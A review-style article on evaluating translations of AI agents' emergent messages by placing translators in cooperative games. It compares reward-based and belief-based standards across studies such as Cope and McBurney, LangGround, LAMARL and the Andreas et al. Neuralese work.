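# Testing Translations of AI Agents' Messages by Using Them in Cooperative Games

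## How a translated message is tested inside a game

Emergent communication is the branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents develop their own signals. Researchers give two or more agents a joint task and a message channel, but no vocabulary. The agents learn to use the channel because it helps them with the task, and they end up with a code that works between them but that people generally cannot read. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) traces the deep-learning form of this research to papers from 2016 and 2017. It notes that researchers in the field often cite communication with people as an application but have seldom tried it.

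People who work alongside such agents, or check on them, need the messages in ordinary language. A developer can test a translator between French and English by comparing its output with sentences that a bilingual person wrote. But an invented code has no bilingual speakers, as Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) point out in *Translating Neuralese*. Pairing an agent's message with a person's message from the same situation also proves little, because the two may serve different purposes. Researchers therefore test the translator in use, by putting it between two partners who must cooperate and seeing how well the team does.

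The difficulty now extends to language models that start out fluent in English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of such models different parts of the information needed to treat a fictional alien patient, and every character the models sent used up time. Some pairs of the stronger models, when they could also confer between rounds, settled on strings such as "@L12gA", an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the patient for twelve seconds, starting from the left. Codes differed from run to run, even with the same model. The researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode the strings, but they did not test this on people.

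### Two games with private information

A cooperative game is a task in which two or more players share one reward and each knows something the others need. Because they share the reward, the players have no motive to mislead each other. Their private information gives them a reason to talk. If they already knew everything, they could do well in silence, and the game could not test their messages.

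The simplest case is the reference game, in which a speaker describes a target and a listener picks it out from several candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used a version with two candidates in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. The game draws two images at random and shows only the speaker which one is the target. The speaker sends a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols. The listener sees the symbol and both images, then picks one. Both players receive 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. The listener sees the images in random order, so the speaker has to convey something about the target image itself rather than its position.

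Andreas and colleagues built a driving game in which two cars must cross a small grid map with a road junction, and both drivers can send messages. Each driver knows the map and its own car's position, heading and destination, but cannot see the other car. The researchers told human players that they were driving in thick fog. At each step a driver can go forward or back, turn left or right, or wait, and can also send the other driver a message. The drivers could avoid a crash by reporting their exact coordinates at every step, or by sending messages only when they enter and leave the junction. Someone watching the cars pass safely cannot tell which of these the agents are doing, which is one reason to translate their messages.

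Andreas and colleagues write both games in the same form. A player makes an observation *x*, receives a message *z* from the partner, takes an action *u* and sends a message in turn. Two probability distributions describe a whole language: *p*(*z* | *x*), the messages a speaker sends in each situation, and *p*(*u* | *x*, *z*), what a listener does on receiving them. Both the English people use in the game and the agents' code can be described this way, which makes it possible to look for a translation between them.

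### Why a partner trained apart cannot read the code

At the start of training, the messages mean nothing. The speaker sends symbols more or less at random and the listener guesses. When a guess succeeds, the reward adjusts both neural networks so that the same symbol and the same choice become more likely in similar situations. Over many thousands of rounds, the two develop a usable code. This process is hard to start because a speaker gains nothing from informative messages until a listener uses them. *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to train the players centrally and let the correction computed for the listener pass back through the channel to the speaker. The result is a machine-invented protocol, a message code that agents develop while trained together, with no meaning assigned in advance. The messages need not be symbols; in the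 driving game of Andreas and colleagues, each one is a list of 64 numbers.

Nothing in such a game favours one assignment of messages to meanings over another. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the speaker's messages are shuffled and the listener adapts to the shuffle, the team earns exactly what it earned before. Yet a speaker with one shuffle and a listener with another cannot work together. For example, with ten meanings and ten symbols, one symbol to each meaning, there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes. If two teams arrive at their codes independently and each code is equally likely, a speaker from the first team and a listener from the second will agree on any given meaning one time in ten, the same as if the listener ignored the messages and guessed.

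The same thing happens without any messages. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Partners who trained together always succeed, while strangers score a tenth of a point on average. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. In all these cases the agents fail because, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) puts it, neither knows which convention the other learned.

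One response is to train agents so that they never acquire arbitrary habits. In the other-play method of Hu and colleagues, an agent trains with randomly relabelled copies of its partner, so only strategies that still work after relabelling are rewarded. With levers, this works if one of them stands out. When messages take no effort to send, it prevents communication, because no symbol can stand for anything if every relabelling of the symbols has to do equally well. Bullard and colleagues get around this only by making some messages harder to send than others and some meanings more common. Translation instead leaves the arbitrary code as it is and gives the outsider a key to it.

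### The translator and the possible swaps

A translator here is any function that turns protocol messages into natural language or the reverse. The definition is broad because translators differ considerably. Lazaridou and colleagues train the speaker partly on naming images, so that each symbol has a word attached, and their translator looks up that word. Andreas and colleagues build a two-way dictionary between message vectors and short phrases that people have used in the same situations. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) collects the messages from a game into a corpus and applies machine-translation methods that need no paired sentences.

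Cope and McBurney learn two functions, one for outgoing messages and one for incoming messages, which need not be inverses. They mainly translate between the codes of two groups of agents, but in one version the target code consists of three plain driving instructions that a person can follow. The functions take the player's observation as input along with the message. A translator that receives the speaker's observation could produce a helpful sentence even if the speaker's message were empty, and a good score would then come partly from the translator.

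In an interchange test, one partner in the game receives translated messages instead of the originals, and the run is scored by task reward. This creates a mixed team, meaning one whose members were not trained together. The translator can be placed at several points, and the partner on the other side of it may be a live person, a recording, or a model human, which is a model fitted to human data and used in place of a person.

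| Speaker | Translation | Listener | Can the human side react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Protocol into words | Live person | Yes; the person can puzzle over a phrase or get used to the translator's habits |
| Agent | Protocol into words | Model human | Only in ways the model picked up from human data |
| Live person | Words into protocol | Agent | Yes; the person can rephrase after a failure, if the game allows another message |
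| Recorded person | Words into protocol | Agent | No; words and moves stay as they were in the original game |

Lazaridou and colleagues used the first design when they showed people two images and the speaker's word and asked which image fitted the word better. Andreas and colleagues used the second for their reference games, with a simple model that scores how well a phrase matches each candidate. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) uses the first and third. In its reference game, agents receive people's messages and people receive agents' messages, after a step that aligns parts of the two.

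To test translation by replay in the driving game, Andreas and colleagues took the full record of one human player from a game between two people and ran it again with an agent in the other car. The recorded driver makes the same moves and sends the same words as before, whatever the agent does or says. The agent receives those words in translation and has to avoid the recorded driver's car. Replay therefore tests translation only from human words into the agent's protocol. It is easy to run and exactly repeatable, but the human cannot correct misunderstandings as people do in conversation. Live play allows those corrections but brings in other influences, such as a player's opinion of machines. Two designs guard against this by hiding the partner's identity. Cope and McBurney switched at random between message senders from one round to the next, and *Dynamic population-based meta-learning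 for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) told participants in its reference game that their partner might be a person or a trained agent, without saying which.

### What researchers measure

In a reference game, the usual measure is the success rate, the share of rounds in which the listener picks the target. If the payoffs are 1 and 0, this equals the average reward. Longer games need more than a success rate. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues report the reward and the completion rate, which is the share of games in which the players finish the task. Cope and McBurney have a live person drive and count the time steps until the car reaches its goal.

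Completion rate, reward and time can give different results for the same translation. In a grid game that Cope and McBurney also use, the team loses a point for every step on which a given agent has not yet reached its goal, and gains one when the agent arrives. An agent that arrives on its third step contributes −1 and one that arrives on its ninth contributes −7, but both count as completions. A vague translation that makes a listener wander before finding the right place may therefore reduce the reward or increase the time without changing the completion rate.

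Whatever the measure, a raw score needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is the score the team gets with no message or with a random translation, and the ceiling is the score of partners who share a language.

Measuring how much the messages contribute requires a floor, which is the score when the listener receives no message or a random one. A success rate of 60 per cent is only slightly better than chance when there are two candidates, but far better when there are ten. At the junction, two cars may avoid each other most of the time because their routes seldom cross. The two versions of the floor can differ, since a listener that hears nothing relies on what it can see, while one that trusts a random phrase may drive into a collision. Cope and McBurney also use the silent version to check whether the messages help at all. If blocking the channel does not lower the team's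 reward, there is no evidence that they do, and the quality of the translation may not matter.

The ceiling matters because a good translator can score poorly when the game is hard. Suppose the candidates are two nearly identical shades of blue and two English speakers succeed only 62 per cent of the time. A translator that scores 60 per cent has lost almost nothing. The ceiling can be the success rate of agents using their own code or of people using English, and the two may differ. The discussion of how much a success rate reveals covers the difficulties of calculating where a score falls between floor and ceiling.

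### Two questions in dispute

Researchers disagree about what a good score shows about a translation. Suppose one car's message means roughly "I am at the north entrance, heading south", and the translator renders it as "wait". The other driver waits, nobody crashes, and the team collects its full reward. This translation is excellent if its purpose is to let a new team succeed, but it fails if its purpose is to give the listener true beliefs, because the driver still doesn't know where the other car is. The two standards nearly coincide in a two-candidate reference game, since picking the right image mostly requires knowing which one the speaker meant. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes how far success and understanding can diverge even without a translator. In its game, the speaker sees a situation but never sees what the listener does about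 it, and both learn only from the reward. A pair can then earn full reward while the speaker takes a signal to call for one action and the listener performs another.

The second dispute is over whether a live person's score or a model's should count. Translations are meant for people, but people are slow and expensive to recruit, and their answers vary. A model human gives the same answer every time, but its score is useful only to the extent that it behaves like a person. How a model listener was trained also matters a great deal. A fixed listener, trained beforehand on human language and then left unchanged, can succeed only if the words mean roughly what they ordinarily mean. A co-trained listener, which learned together with the speaker under test, may have adapted to that speaker's peculiarities and could score well on phrases that no English speaker would understand.

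## The view that a good translation is one that lets a new team succeed

People build translators so that partners who never trained together can cooperate. If that is the purpose, the quantity to measure is the mixed team's reward, and a good translation is one that raises it. Cope and McBurney give the example of passers-by who find someone injured on a London street. They have never worked together, but they can organise help straight away because they all speak English and so already share a set of conventions. A translator lets an agent use such conventions.

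This standard has practical advantages. Nobody has to decide what a list of 64 numbers means before testing a translation of it, and with an invented code that question may have no clear answer. The reward also reflects qualities that comparing meanings would leave out, such as how long a message takes to read. An accurate description of an oncoming car doesn't help a driver who crashes before finishing it, and the team's score will be lower as a result. A developer can also use the reward to compare a translator with very different solutions, such as an agent that copies people's messages or one that learned some English during training, and choose whichever makes the best partner.

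Researchers still describe the aim this way. A paper in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) aims to train agents that act quickly and understand what their human teammates write. Its method compresses sentences written by a language model into short lists of numbers, which the agents learn to act on.

Cope and McBurney put the standard into a formula. Let Π be a team that already works together, Π₋ₖ the same team without its member *k*, and *R* the average total reward a team earns. The newcomer, which they call the joiner, should follow the strategy π′ that maximises

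*R*({π′} ∪ Π₋ₖ)

This expression has no term for meaning. Only the newcomer's first meeting with the team counts, because Cope and McBurney have in mind teams that cannot let a newcomer practise with them. The newcomer has to learn everything beforehand from a recording of the team at work.

### Asking what the agent would have said

For each moment when one team member spoke and another listened, the recording contains the speaker's observation *o*ₛ, the message *m*, the listener's observation *o*ᵣ and the action the listener then took. The obvious way to use the recording is imitation learning, which trains neural networks to copy the recorded behaviour. One network learns to predict *m* from *o*ₛ, and another learns to predict the action from *o*ᵣ and *m*. Cope and McBurney use this as their baseline.

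Their own method starts by training a new group of agents together in the same game, without the recording, until the group has its own protocol. They then take the agent whose role matches the one they want to fill. This agent can play the game, but the target team doesn't understand its messages.

The next stage is a translator for sending. The researchers go through the recording, show the pretrained agent each speaker's observation *o*ₛ and note the message *m*′ that it would have sent there. This gives them two messages for the same situation, one in each code. A network τₛ learns to turn the agent's message into the team's:

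τₛ(*o*ₛ, *m*′) ≈ *m*

The last stage is a translator for receiving. The network τᵣ takes what a listener has, namely its own observation and the incoming message, and learns to predict what the pretrained agent would have sent in the recorded speaker's place:

τᵣ(*o*ᵣ, *m*) ≈ *m*′

Here the speaker's observation supplies the training targets but is never an input, because a listener in a live game cannot see it. In play, the joiner chooses its own message *m*′ for the situation *o* and sends τₛ(*o*, *m*′). When it receives a message *m*, it computes τᵣ(*o*, *m*) and acts as if a partner from its old group had sent the result. Computing the score requires no theory of meaning, but the training assumes a simple one, that two messages correspond if speakers would send them in the same situation.

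Because the functions take the observation as an input, they can translate the same message differently in different situations, unlike a dictionary. Suppose the pretrained agent's message names the listener's goal, while the target team uses steering instructions. The same "goal three" should then become "turn clockwise" or "accelerate" depending on the listener's position and heading, which the speaker can see in Cope and McBurney's driving game. The network could also ignore *m*′ and use only the observation, as the imitation learner does. Comparing the network with the imitation learner can therefore show whether the agent's message contributes anything to the translation.

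### Results against imitation

The first of the two games is played on a 5 × 5 grid, where three agents must each reach a goal square within ten steps. An agent cannot see its own goal until it is on or next to that square, but it knows where another agent's goal is to within one square. It has five symbols for passing this information on.

Cope and McBurney tested what the trained team's reward depended on. Blocking the messages lowered it by about as much as hiding part of each agent's observation from the network that chooses its moves. They intended the second test to measure skills that an agent can learn without the team, such as finding a goal once it knows roughly where to look. If the reward had not fallen in that test, the agents might just have been following instructions. The test is hard to interpret, however, because they say they hid what only that agent can see when describing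 the method, but what all the agents can see when describing the results.

The researchers then recorded 100 games, built joiners by both methods and tested each joiner over 500 games in place of a member of the team. Both joiners did as well as the original member. When the researchers kept only the recorded moments in which that member stood in the first two columns of the grid, the imitator did much worse, but the translating joiner did as well as before. An imitator learns only from the situations in its recording, so one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. The translating joiner had already explored the whole grid while its group was inventing a protocol.

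In the driving game, two cars head for two of eight fixed goals, and each driver knows only the partner's goal. One version has a circular pit in the middle, with a large penalty for driving into it. Without the pit, the translating joiner was better when recordings were scarce, but the imitator improved faster as recordings were added and was better with 1,000 recorded games. Even with that many recordings, adding the pit greatly reduced the imitator's reward, while the translating joiner's hardly changed. Skilled drivers avoid the pit, so recordings of them contain little about getting out of it.

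These are good results for translation as a way to build teammates, which is the formula's standard. They are weaker evidence about which of two translations is better. Both joiners drive as well as talk, so an imitator that understood every message but could not steer away from the pit would still have scored badly. A fair comparison of messages would use the same driver and change only the sender.

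### The trial with a human driver

Cope and McBurney did this in their last experiment, with a human driver. To collect data from human play, they first had one person steer both cars at once, with both goals in view, and ran the game at two frames per second to make this possible. The 70 games contained moves but no messages, so the researchers added messages by assuming that each driver was following the other's instructions. Every move one car made became a message from the other car. They dropped the moments in which the person was not pressing a movement key. Because the cars are interchangeable, they also made a second copy of each game with the roles swapped, for a total of 140 games.

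The target language therefore has three phrases: "Accelerate", "Turn Clockwise" and "Turn Anti-Clockwise". These are a person's movements relabelled as messages, which nobody actually sent. The 140 games contain only 70 games' worth of human behaviour.

In the trial, a player steered one car and saw the eight possible goals and the latest instruction, but not which goal was correct. The player did not know whether the instructions came from the translating agent, the imitator or a program that sent random ones. A new instruction appeared every half second, partly so that rapid changes would not reveal the random sender. On average, players reached the goal sooner with the translating agent's instructions than with random ones, while the imitator's instructions were no more useful than random ones.

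The players were the researchers themselves, according to a caption. They don't report how many of them took part, or whether the person who drove in the recorded games also played in the trial. If so, that player may have received instructions in a style close to their own driving. The comparison between senders is still informative, because the same people drove in all three conditions and did not know who was guiding them, but it is weak evidence about people in general.

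The random sender gives the trial a floor, but the trial has no ceiling, which a person sending the same three instructions would have provided. The trial also tested only sending, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a defined target team. The opposite direction would probably have been harder. "Turn Clockwise" is compatible with several of the eight goals, so a translator working from the instruction and the listener's own position would often have to guess. A player who simply obeys can also reach the goal without forming any true belief about where it is.

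The translating agent and the imitator learned to send from the same 140 games, with the same observations and target messages. The main difference is that the translating agent also had the pretrained agent's message to work from. That message came from the same observation, so its value must lie in what pretraining had taught the agent to pick out, such as the direction of the goal. This seems to have been a large advantage with only 70 real games to learn from.

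### Training agents to speak near English

Cope and McBurney leave the agents' protocol unchanged and learn the translation afterwards. LangGround, the method in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024), instead changes the training so that the messages end up close to English sentences, which makes translation a simple lookup.

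It depends on sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, here 256 of them, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The agents' messages are also lists of 256 numbers, so a message and a sentence can be compared directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Li and colleagues first had copies of the language model GPT-4 play the game through a text interface. They saved what each copy saw, what it did and what it told its teammates, which gave between about 1,900 and 2,550 examples per game. Then they trained new agents by trial and error as usual, with one addition. Whenever an agent met a situation and chose an action that also occurred in the GPT-4 examples, the training penalised it by

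1 − cos(*c*, *c*ₕ)

where *c* is the agent's message and *c*ₕ is the embedding of what GPT-4 had said. A weight sets how much this penalty counts against the ordinary reward. If the weight is too high the agents fail to learn the game, and if it is too low their messages drift away from English. In situations that are missing from the examples, only the reward shapes the message.

The researchers translate a message by finding the GPT-4 sentence whose embedding is most similar to it. For instance, when an agent at position (0, 3) could not see its target, the sentence nearest to its message was "moving down from (0, 3)". To translate a teammate's sentence for the agents, the researchers give the agents its embedding. Because messages are matched to existing sentences, the translator can produce only sentences that GPT-4 used during data collection. The method also needs reference sentences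 for a wide range of situations. When half the situations in a larger game had one, the agents' messages in the other half had an average similarity of 0.30 with the appropriate sentences, compared with 0.67 when three quarters had one.

Li and colleagues tested these agents with a teammate they had never met, using a language model in place of a person because, they say, time and resources were limited. Each mixed team had two trained agents and one GPT-4 player. In predator-prey, three players search a 5 × 5 grid for a stationary target and must all reach it within 20 steps. In the easier version they can see one square around them, and in the harder version only the square they stand on. In the bomb-disposal game, three players search five rooms for five bombs and cut coloured wires in the right order. No player has cutters for all three colours.

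They compared LangGround with two kinds of agent that had no exposure to English. The autoencoder agents learn to send messages from which a network could reconstruct what they saw, so the messages are informative but unrelated to sentences. The silent agents send nothing. The figures below are average steps to finish, with standard deviations, over 24 games per condition. Fewer steps are better.

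| Team | Predator-prey, easier | Predator-prey, harder | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents only | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| Language models only | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| Two LangGround agents and a language model | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Two autoencoder agents and a language model | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| Two silent agents and a language model | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

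The mixed LangGround team beat the silent team in all three games. In the harder predator-prey game, the silent team used all 20 steps every time. Li and colleagues say the mixed team did better than both baselines because its members shared information effectively through the aligned messages.

The comparison with the silent team cannot show this, however. Two of the three players in each mixed team trained together, so they may understand each other's messages even if the language model does not. That would explain why the autoencoder agents, whose messages are noise to the language model, finished bomb disposal 12 steps sooner than the silent agents. Only the comparison between LangGround and the autoencoder agents isolates the translation, and that evidence is weak. LangGround was ahead by 1.8 and 2.0 steps in the predator-prey games and behind by 2.9 in bomb disposal. With 24 games per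 condition and such large standard deviations, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 steps, so chance could account for each difference.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the uneven pattern and suggest that in harder games the reward pulls the messages towards what works for the team and away from English. Their slides give mixed-team results for the two predator-prey games but omit those for the third game, in which an ungrounded baseline did better.

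To see whether agents could talk about new situations, the researchers trained a group without ever placing the target in four particular locations, then tested the group with the target there. The agents still completed the task. The example translations gave the right location in three cases, but when the target was at (1, 1), the translation gave its location as (1, 0). On a small grid, an error of one square may make little difference to a team's performance, so the team's reward can easily hide this sort of mistranslation.

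### Strangers from separate training runs

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of LangGround on a much larger scale, with no language model in the team. Four agents had to catch two moving targets on an 18 × 18 grid, and each could see only the 5 × 5 area around it. The researchers trained several teams separately with the same method and then mixed their members. The compositions ranged from four agents of one team (AAAA) through AAAB, AABB and AABC to four agents from four different teams (ABCD). Each composition played 25,000 games, and its score was its share of successes.

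They compared five kinds of agent. The first used an ordinary invented protocol, the second added the autoencoder training described above, the third was their version of LangGround, and the fourth sent no messages. The fifth was their own design, LAMARL, whose agents learn to describe what they see in a tiny human-made language with words such as "Prey", "North" and "East". A rule-based program supplies correct descriptions during training. The agents send these words to each other, so a person can read their messages without a translator.

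Mixing hardly affected the silent agents, which had no messages to misunderstand. Their small loss probably came from incompatible ways of moving. The agents with invented protocols did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed, and the LangGround agents lost about as much as those with no link to language. The LAMARL agents' success rate also fell, but it remained the highest in every team composition. Toquebiau and colleagues point out that a drop can come from teammates misreading unfamiliar messages or from clashing strategies, and that their experiment cannot easily separate the two.

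These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared mixed teams with other mixed teams, while Toquebiau and colleagues compared each kind of agent with itself before and after mixing. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, LangGround agents also did much worse with a language model than among themselves, taking 8.5 steps instead of 4.3 in the easier predator-prey game and 15.5 instead of 10.9 in the harder one. Both groups therefore found that mixing hurts LangGround agents. They disagree about whether it hurts ungrounded agents more, and the smaller experiment is inconclusive on that question.

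The other important difference is that Toquebiau and colleagues used no translator. Their LangGround agents passed raw lists of numbers to unfamiliar partners. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the lookup replaced each list with the nearest sentence before it reached the language model, which discarded small deviations. If two separately trained agents produce slightly different numbers for "target to the north", the lookup can still map both to the same sentence, while a neural network that has learned the fine detail of its own partners' numbers may react differently to each.

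Each message in the later experiment also had only 4 numbers instead of 256, which left less room for messages to be distinct. When Toquebiau and colleagues plotted messages by the target's position, those of their LangGround agents overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means cleanly separated groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones, these messages scored 0.06, while the internal representations from which LAMARL agents choose their words scored 0.59. So training messages to resemble sentence embeddings did not, in this version, produce a common language. The experiment did not test what would have happened if the strangers had received the nearest sentence.

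The partners also differed, since GPT-4 can read any English sentence and may work around an odd one, whereas the agents in the later experiment had learned only from their own teammates. The lookup and GPT-4's flexibility are reasons to prefer Li and colleagues' design as a model of an agent talking to a person. Toquebiau and colleagues' design is preferable as a measurement because of its number of games and gradual mixing.

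LAMARL's success suggests that discrete, public words transfer between teams better than private numbers that merely lie near a sentence. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to judge translations. If only the new team's success matters, an agent that learned a small public language during training competes directly with a translator, and here it beat the other methods without translating anything. So that view gives no reason to prefer translation, although people who need to read a protocol that agents have already developed do have one.

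In another experiment with the same game, Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to describe their observations but gave them no way to communicate. These agents did better than silent agents without the language training, so a language-trained agent may raise a mixed team's reward simply by being a better player. Li and colleagues similarly note that, because the GPT-4 examples in their method come from competent play, the language penalty also guides the agents' actions.

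### A tighter code and the same teammate

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends LangGround with a method called GLC. Its agents send short strings of discrete symbols, using 32 bits per step compared with 8,192 for a LangGround message. A separate network maps each string to a list of 256 numbers, and training pushes that list towards the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation. A further penalty encourages agents to send similar messages at about the same time in the same game, so that the whole team shares one code. Translation into English again works by looking up the nearest GPT-4 sentence.

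Du and colleagues repeated the mixed-team test with two trained agents and one GPT-4 player, in the same three games and with 24 games per condition. Their teams needed 7.85 steps in easier predator-prey, 14.23 in the harder version and 18.70 in bomb disposal. Theirs was the only aligned method that beat the autoencoder agents in all three games. The lead was clear in harder predator-prey (3.4 steps, with a standard error of about 1.2) but inconclusive in bomb disposal (1.6 steps, with a standard error of about 2.4).

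Du and colleagues report 8.51 ± 5.76, 15.52 ± 4.79 and 23.20 ± 10.61 steps for LangGround with a language model, almost exactly the 8.5 ± 5.76, 15.5 ± 4.80 and 23.2 ± 10.61 that Li and colleagues had reported. The other baselines are also very near the earlier values. One of the few that moved is the score for silent agents in harder predator-prey, which is now 20.21 steps in a game that Du and colleagues say stops at 20. Fresh runs of 24 games with so much variation would almost never agree this closely in both average and spread. The figures for the older methods are therefore not a second measurement, and the two tables are not independent confirmation that LangGround helps a stranger.

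It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from better messages, because GLC agents are faster to begin with. Playing among themselves, they took 3.56, 7.63 and 18.21 steps, compared with 4.3, 10.9 and 22.0 for the LangGround agents of Li and colleagues. In harder predator-prey, replacing one agent with a language model added 6.6 steps for the GLC team and 4.6 for the LangGround team. The GLC team still finished sooner, which is what matters to someone assembling a team, but these scores don't show which messages the language model understood better.

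Du and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time in harder predator-prey, with teams made up entirely of their own agents. Without the training towards GPT-4's sentences, the team took 10.87 steps, compared with 9.13 for the full version. The overlap in wording between its translated messages and GPT-4's sentences fell from 0.65 to 0.04 on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The team was less than two steps slower even though its messages had become almost unrelated to English. Without the penalty that keeps the code common to the team, the agents were slower still, at 11.26 steps, although their overlap with GPT-4's wording was fairly high at 0.53. Reward among agents that trained together is therefore a poor guide to how readable their messages are. Pairing each reduced version with a language model would be more informative, but Du and colleagues did not report doing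 this.

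## The view that a good translation gives the listener true beliefs

An engineer who checks on a team of agents, unlike a newcomer who joins it, may never play the game herself. She wants to know what the agents report to each other so that she can predict how they will behave in a situation she hasn't watched, or find out why they failed. A translation that would have made her act correctly is of little use to her if it gives her a false belief about what the agent saw.

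Andreas and colleagues designed their translator to help people form true beliefs about what a learned system is doing, as well as to help people and agents work well together. They accept that someone who wanted only good cooperation would naturally choose translations by their effect on the listener's actions.

### The hexagon and the levers

The meaning of a message *z* in a game can be defined in two ways. On the belief definition, it is the probabilities a listener assigns to the situations the speaker might be in, *p*(*x*ₛ | *z*, *x*ₗ), where *x*ₛ is what the speaker sees and *x*ₗ is what the listener sees. On the action definition, it is the probabilities of each move *u* the listener might make after receiving the message, *p*(*u* | *z*, *x*ₗ).

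Andreas and colleagues show with a small invented game that the two definitions can call for opposite translations. The blue language has a separate name for each of three shapes. The red language has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker learns which shape is the target, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the target's size. The hexagon is large and has many sides, another many-sided shape is small, and the third shape is large and has few sides. Two players who use the blue language always succeed. Two who use the red language succeed at best two times in three, because "many" covers both a large shape and a small one.

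Suppose a blue speaker says "hexagon" to a red listener. Under the belief definition, the translator should choose "many", which leaves the listener undecided between two shapes, one of them correct. Under the action definition, it should choose "few", the only red word that guarantees the listener will pull the "large" lever. The listener then succeeds but is certain of the wrong shape.

"Few" does better on an interchange test. If the red listener pulls "small" on hearing "many", a translator that renders "hexagon" as "few" and the other two names correctly wins every round, while the belief-based translator wins two in three. But a listener who next has to fetch the target, or count its sides, will get the hexagon wrong every time with "few" and half the time with "many". The reason to prefer true beliefs is that a listener can use them in tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the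 translation. Someone who will only ever pull these levers would do better with "few".

### Why matching situations is not enough

A simpler method does not use beliefs. It takes the situations in which an agent sent a given message, looks up what people said in those situations, and chooses the most common phrase. Andreas and colleagues call this direct translation and use it as a baseline. Cope and McBurney's translators learn from pairs of messages matched on the same principle.

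The method fails when two speakers choose to talk about different things. In a talk on the work, Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with a slide showing a difficult mathematical formula, to which some speakers respond "not sure" and others "yes". Because both responses occur in the same situation, counting which phrases occur together would give "yes" as a translation of "not sure". The same problem can arise in the driving game, where an agent might report that it is moving from square (0, 3) to square (1, 4) when a person would say "in the intersection".

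### Comparing two beliefs

To compare beliefs, the researchers first have to compute them. They model the listener as someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The belief that message *z* produces in a listener who sees *x*ₗ is

β(*z*, *x*ₗ) = *p*(*x*ₛ | *z*, *x*ₗ) = *p*(*z* | *x*ₛ) *p*(*x*ₛ | *x*ₗ) / Σ *p*(*z* | *x*′) *p*(*x*′ | *x*ₗ)

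where the sum runs over every situation *x*′ that the speaker could be in. The listener starts with the situations that fit what it can see, weights each by how likely a speaker there would be to send this message, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a driver knows that the other car is at one of four places around the junction, all equally likely. A driver at the north entrance says "careful" four times in five and "north side" one time in five, and a driver at any of the other places always says "careful". A listener who hears "north side" knows where the other car is. A listener who hears "careful" gives the north entrance a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.21, slightly less than the 0.25 before the message.

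The formula also works when the message is a list of 64 numbers, provided one knows how likely an agent is to send that list in each situation. Messages in the two languages can therefore be compared by the beliefs they produce. The researchers acknowledge that people and neural networks do not generally work out such probabilities explicitly, but they cite earlier studies in which both behaved roughly as if they did. The "true beliefs" of this view are the conclusions of an ideal listener who knows how speakers use each message.

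The researchers compare two beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each situation, they divide the probability the original message gives it by the probability the translation gives it, and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighted by the original message's probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the beliefs are identical and infinite when the translation excludes a situation that the original message allows. In the lever game, "hexagon" makes a blue listener certain and "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For "few" it is infinite, because "few" excludes the hexagon.

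Two messages may produce the same belief in a listener at one spot and different beliefs in a listener elsewhere. The translation criterion therefore averages over situations:

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ KL( β(*z*, *x*ₗ) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*ₗ) ) | *z*, *z*′ ]

The condition after the bar means that a situation counts for more if speakers would be likely to send both messages in it. The translation of an agent's message *z* is the phrase *z*′ with the lowest *q*. Likewise, the translation of a phrase *z*′ is the agent's message *z* with the lowest *q*.

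In the junction example, imagine an agent that sends a certain vector only from the north entrance. Direct translation renders it as "careful", which people say there 80 per cent of the time. Under the belief criterion, "careful" has a divergence of log(1/0.21), about 1.56, and "north side" has a divergence of 0, so the criterion chooses the rarer phrase. Andreas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If people play the game using several strategies that share no messages, and only one strategy's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, the criterion will translate every agent message into a phrase from that strategy, even if few people use it. Human players do differ in this way. Some drivers give their position on the map and others give it relative to something else, and some people tell colours apart by lightness and others by hue.

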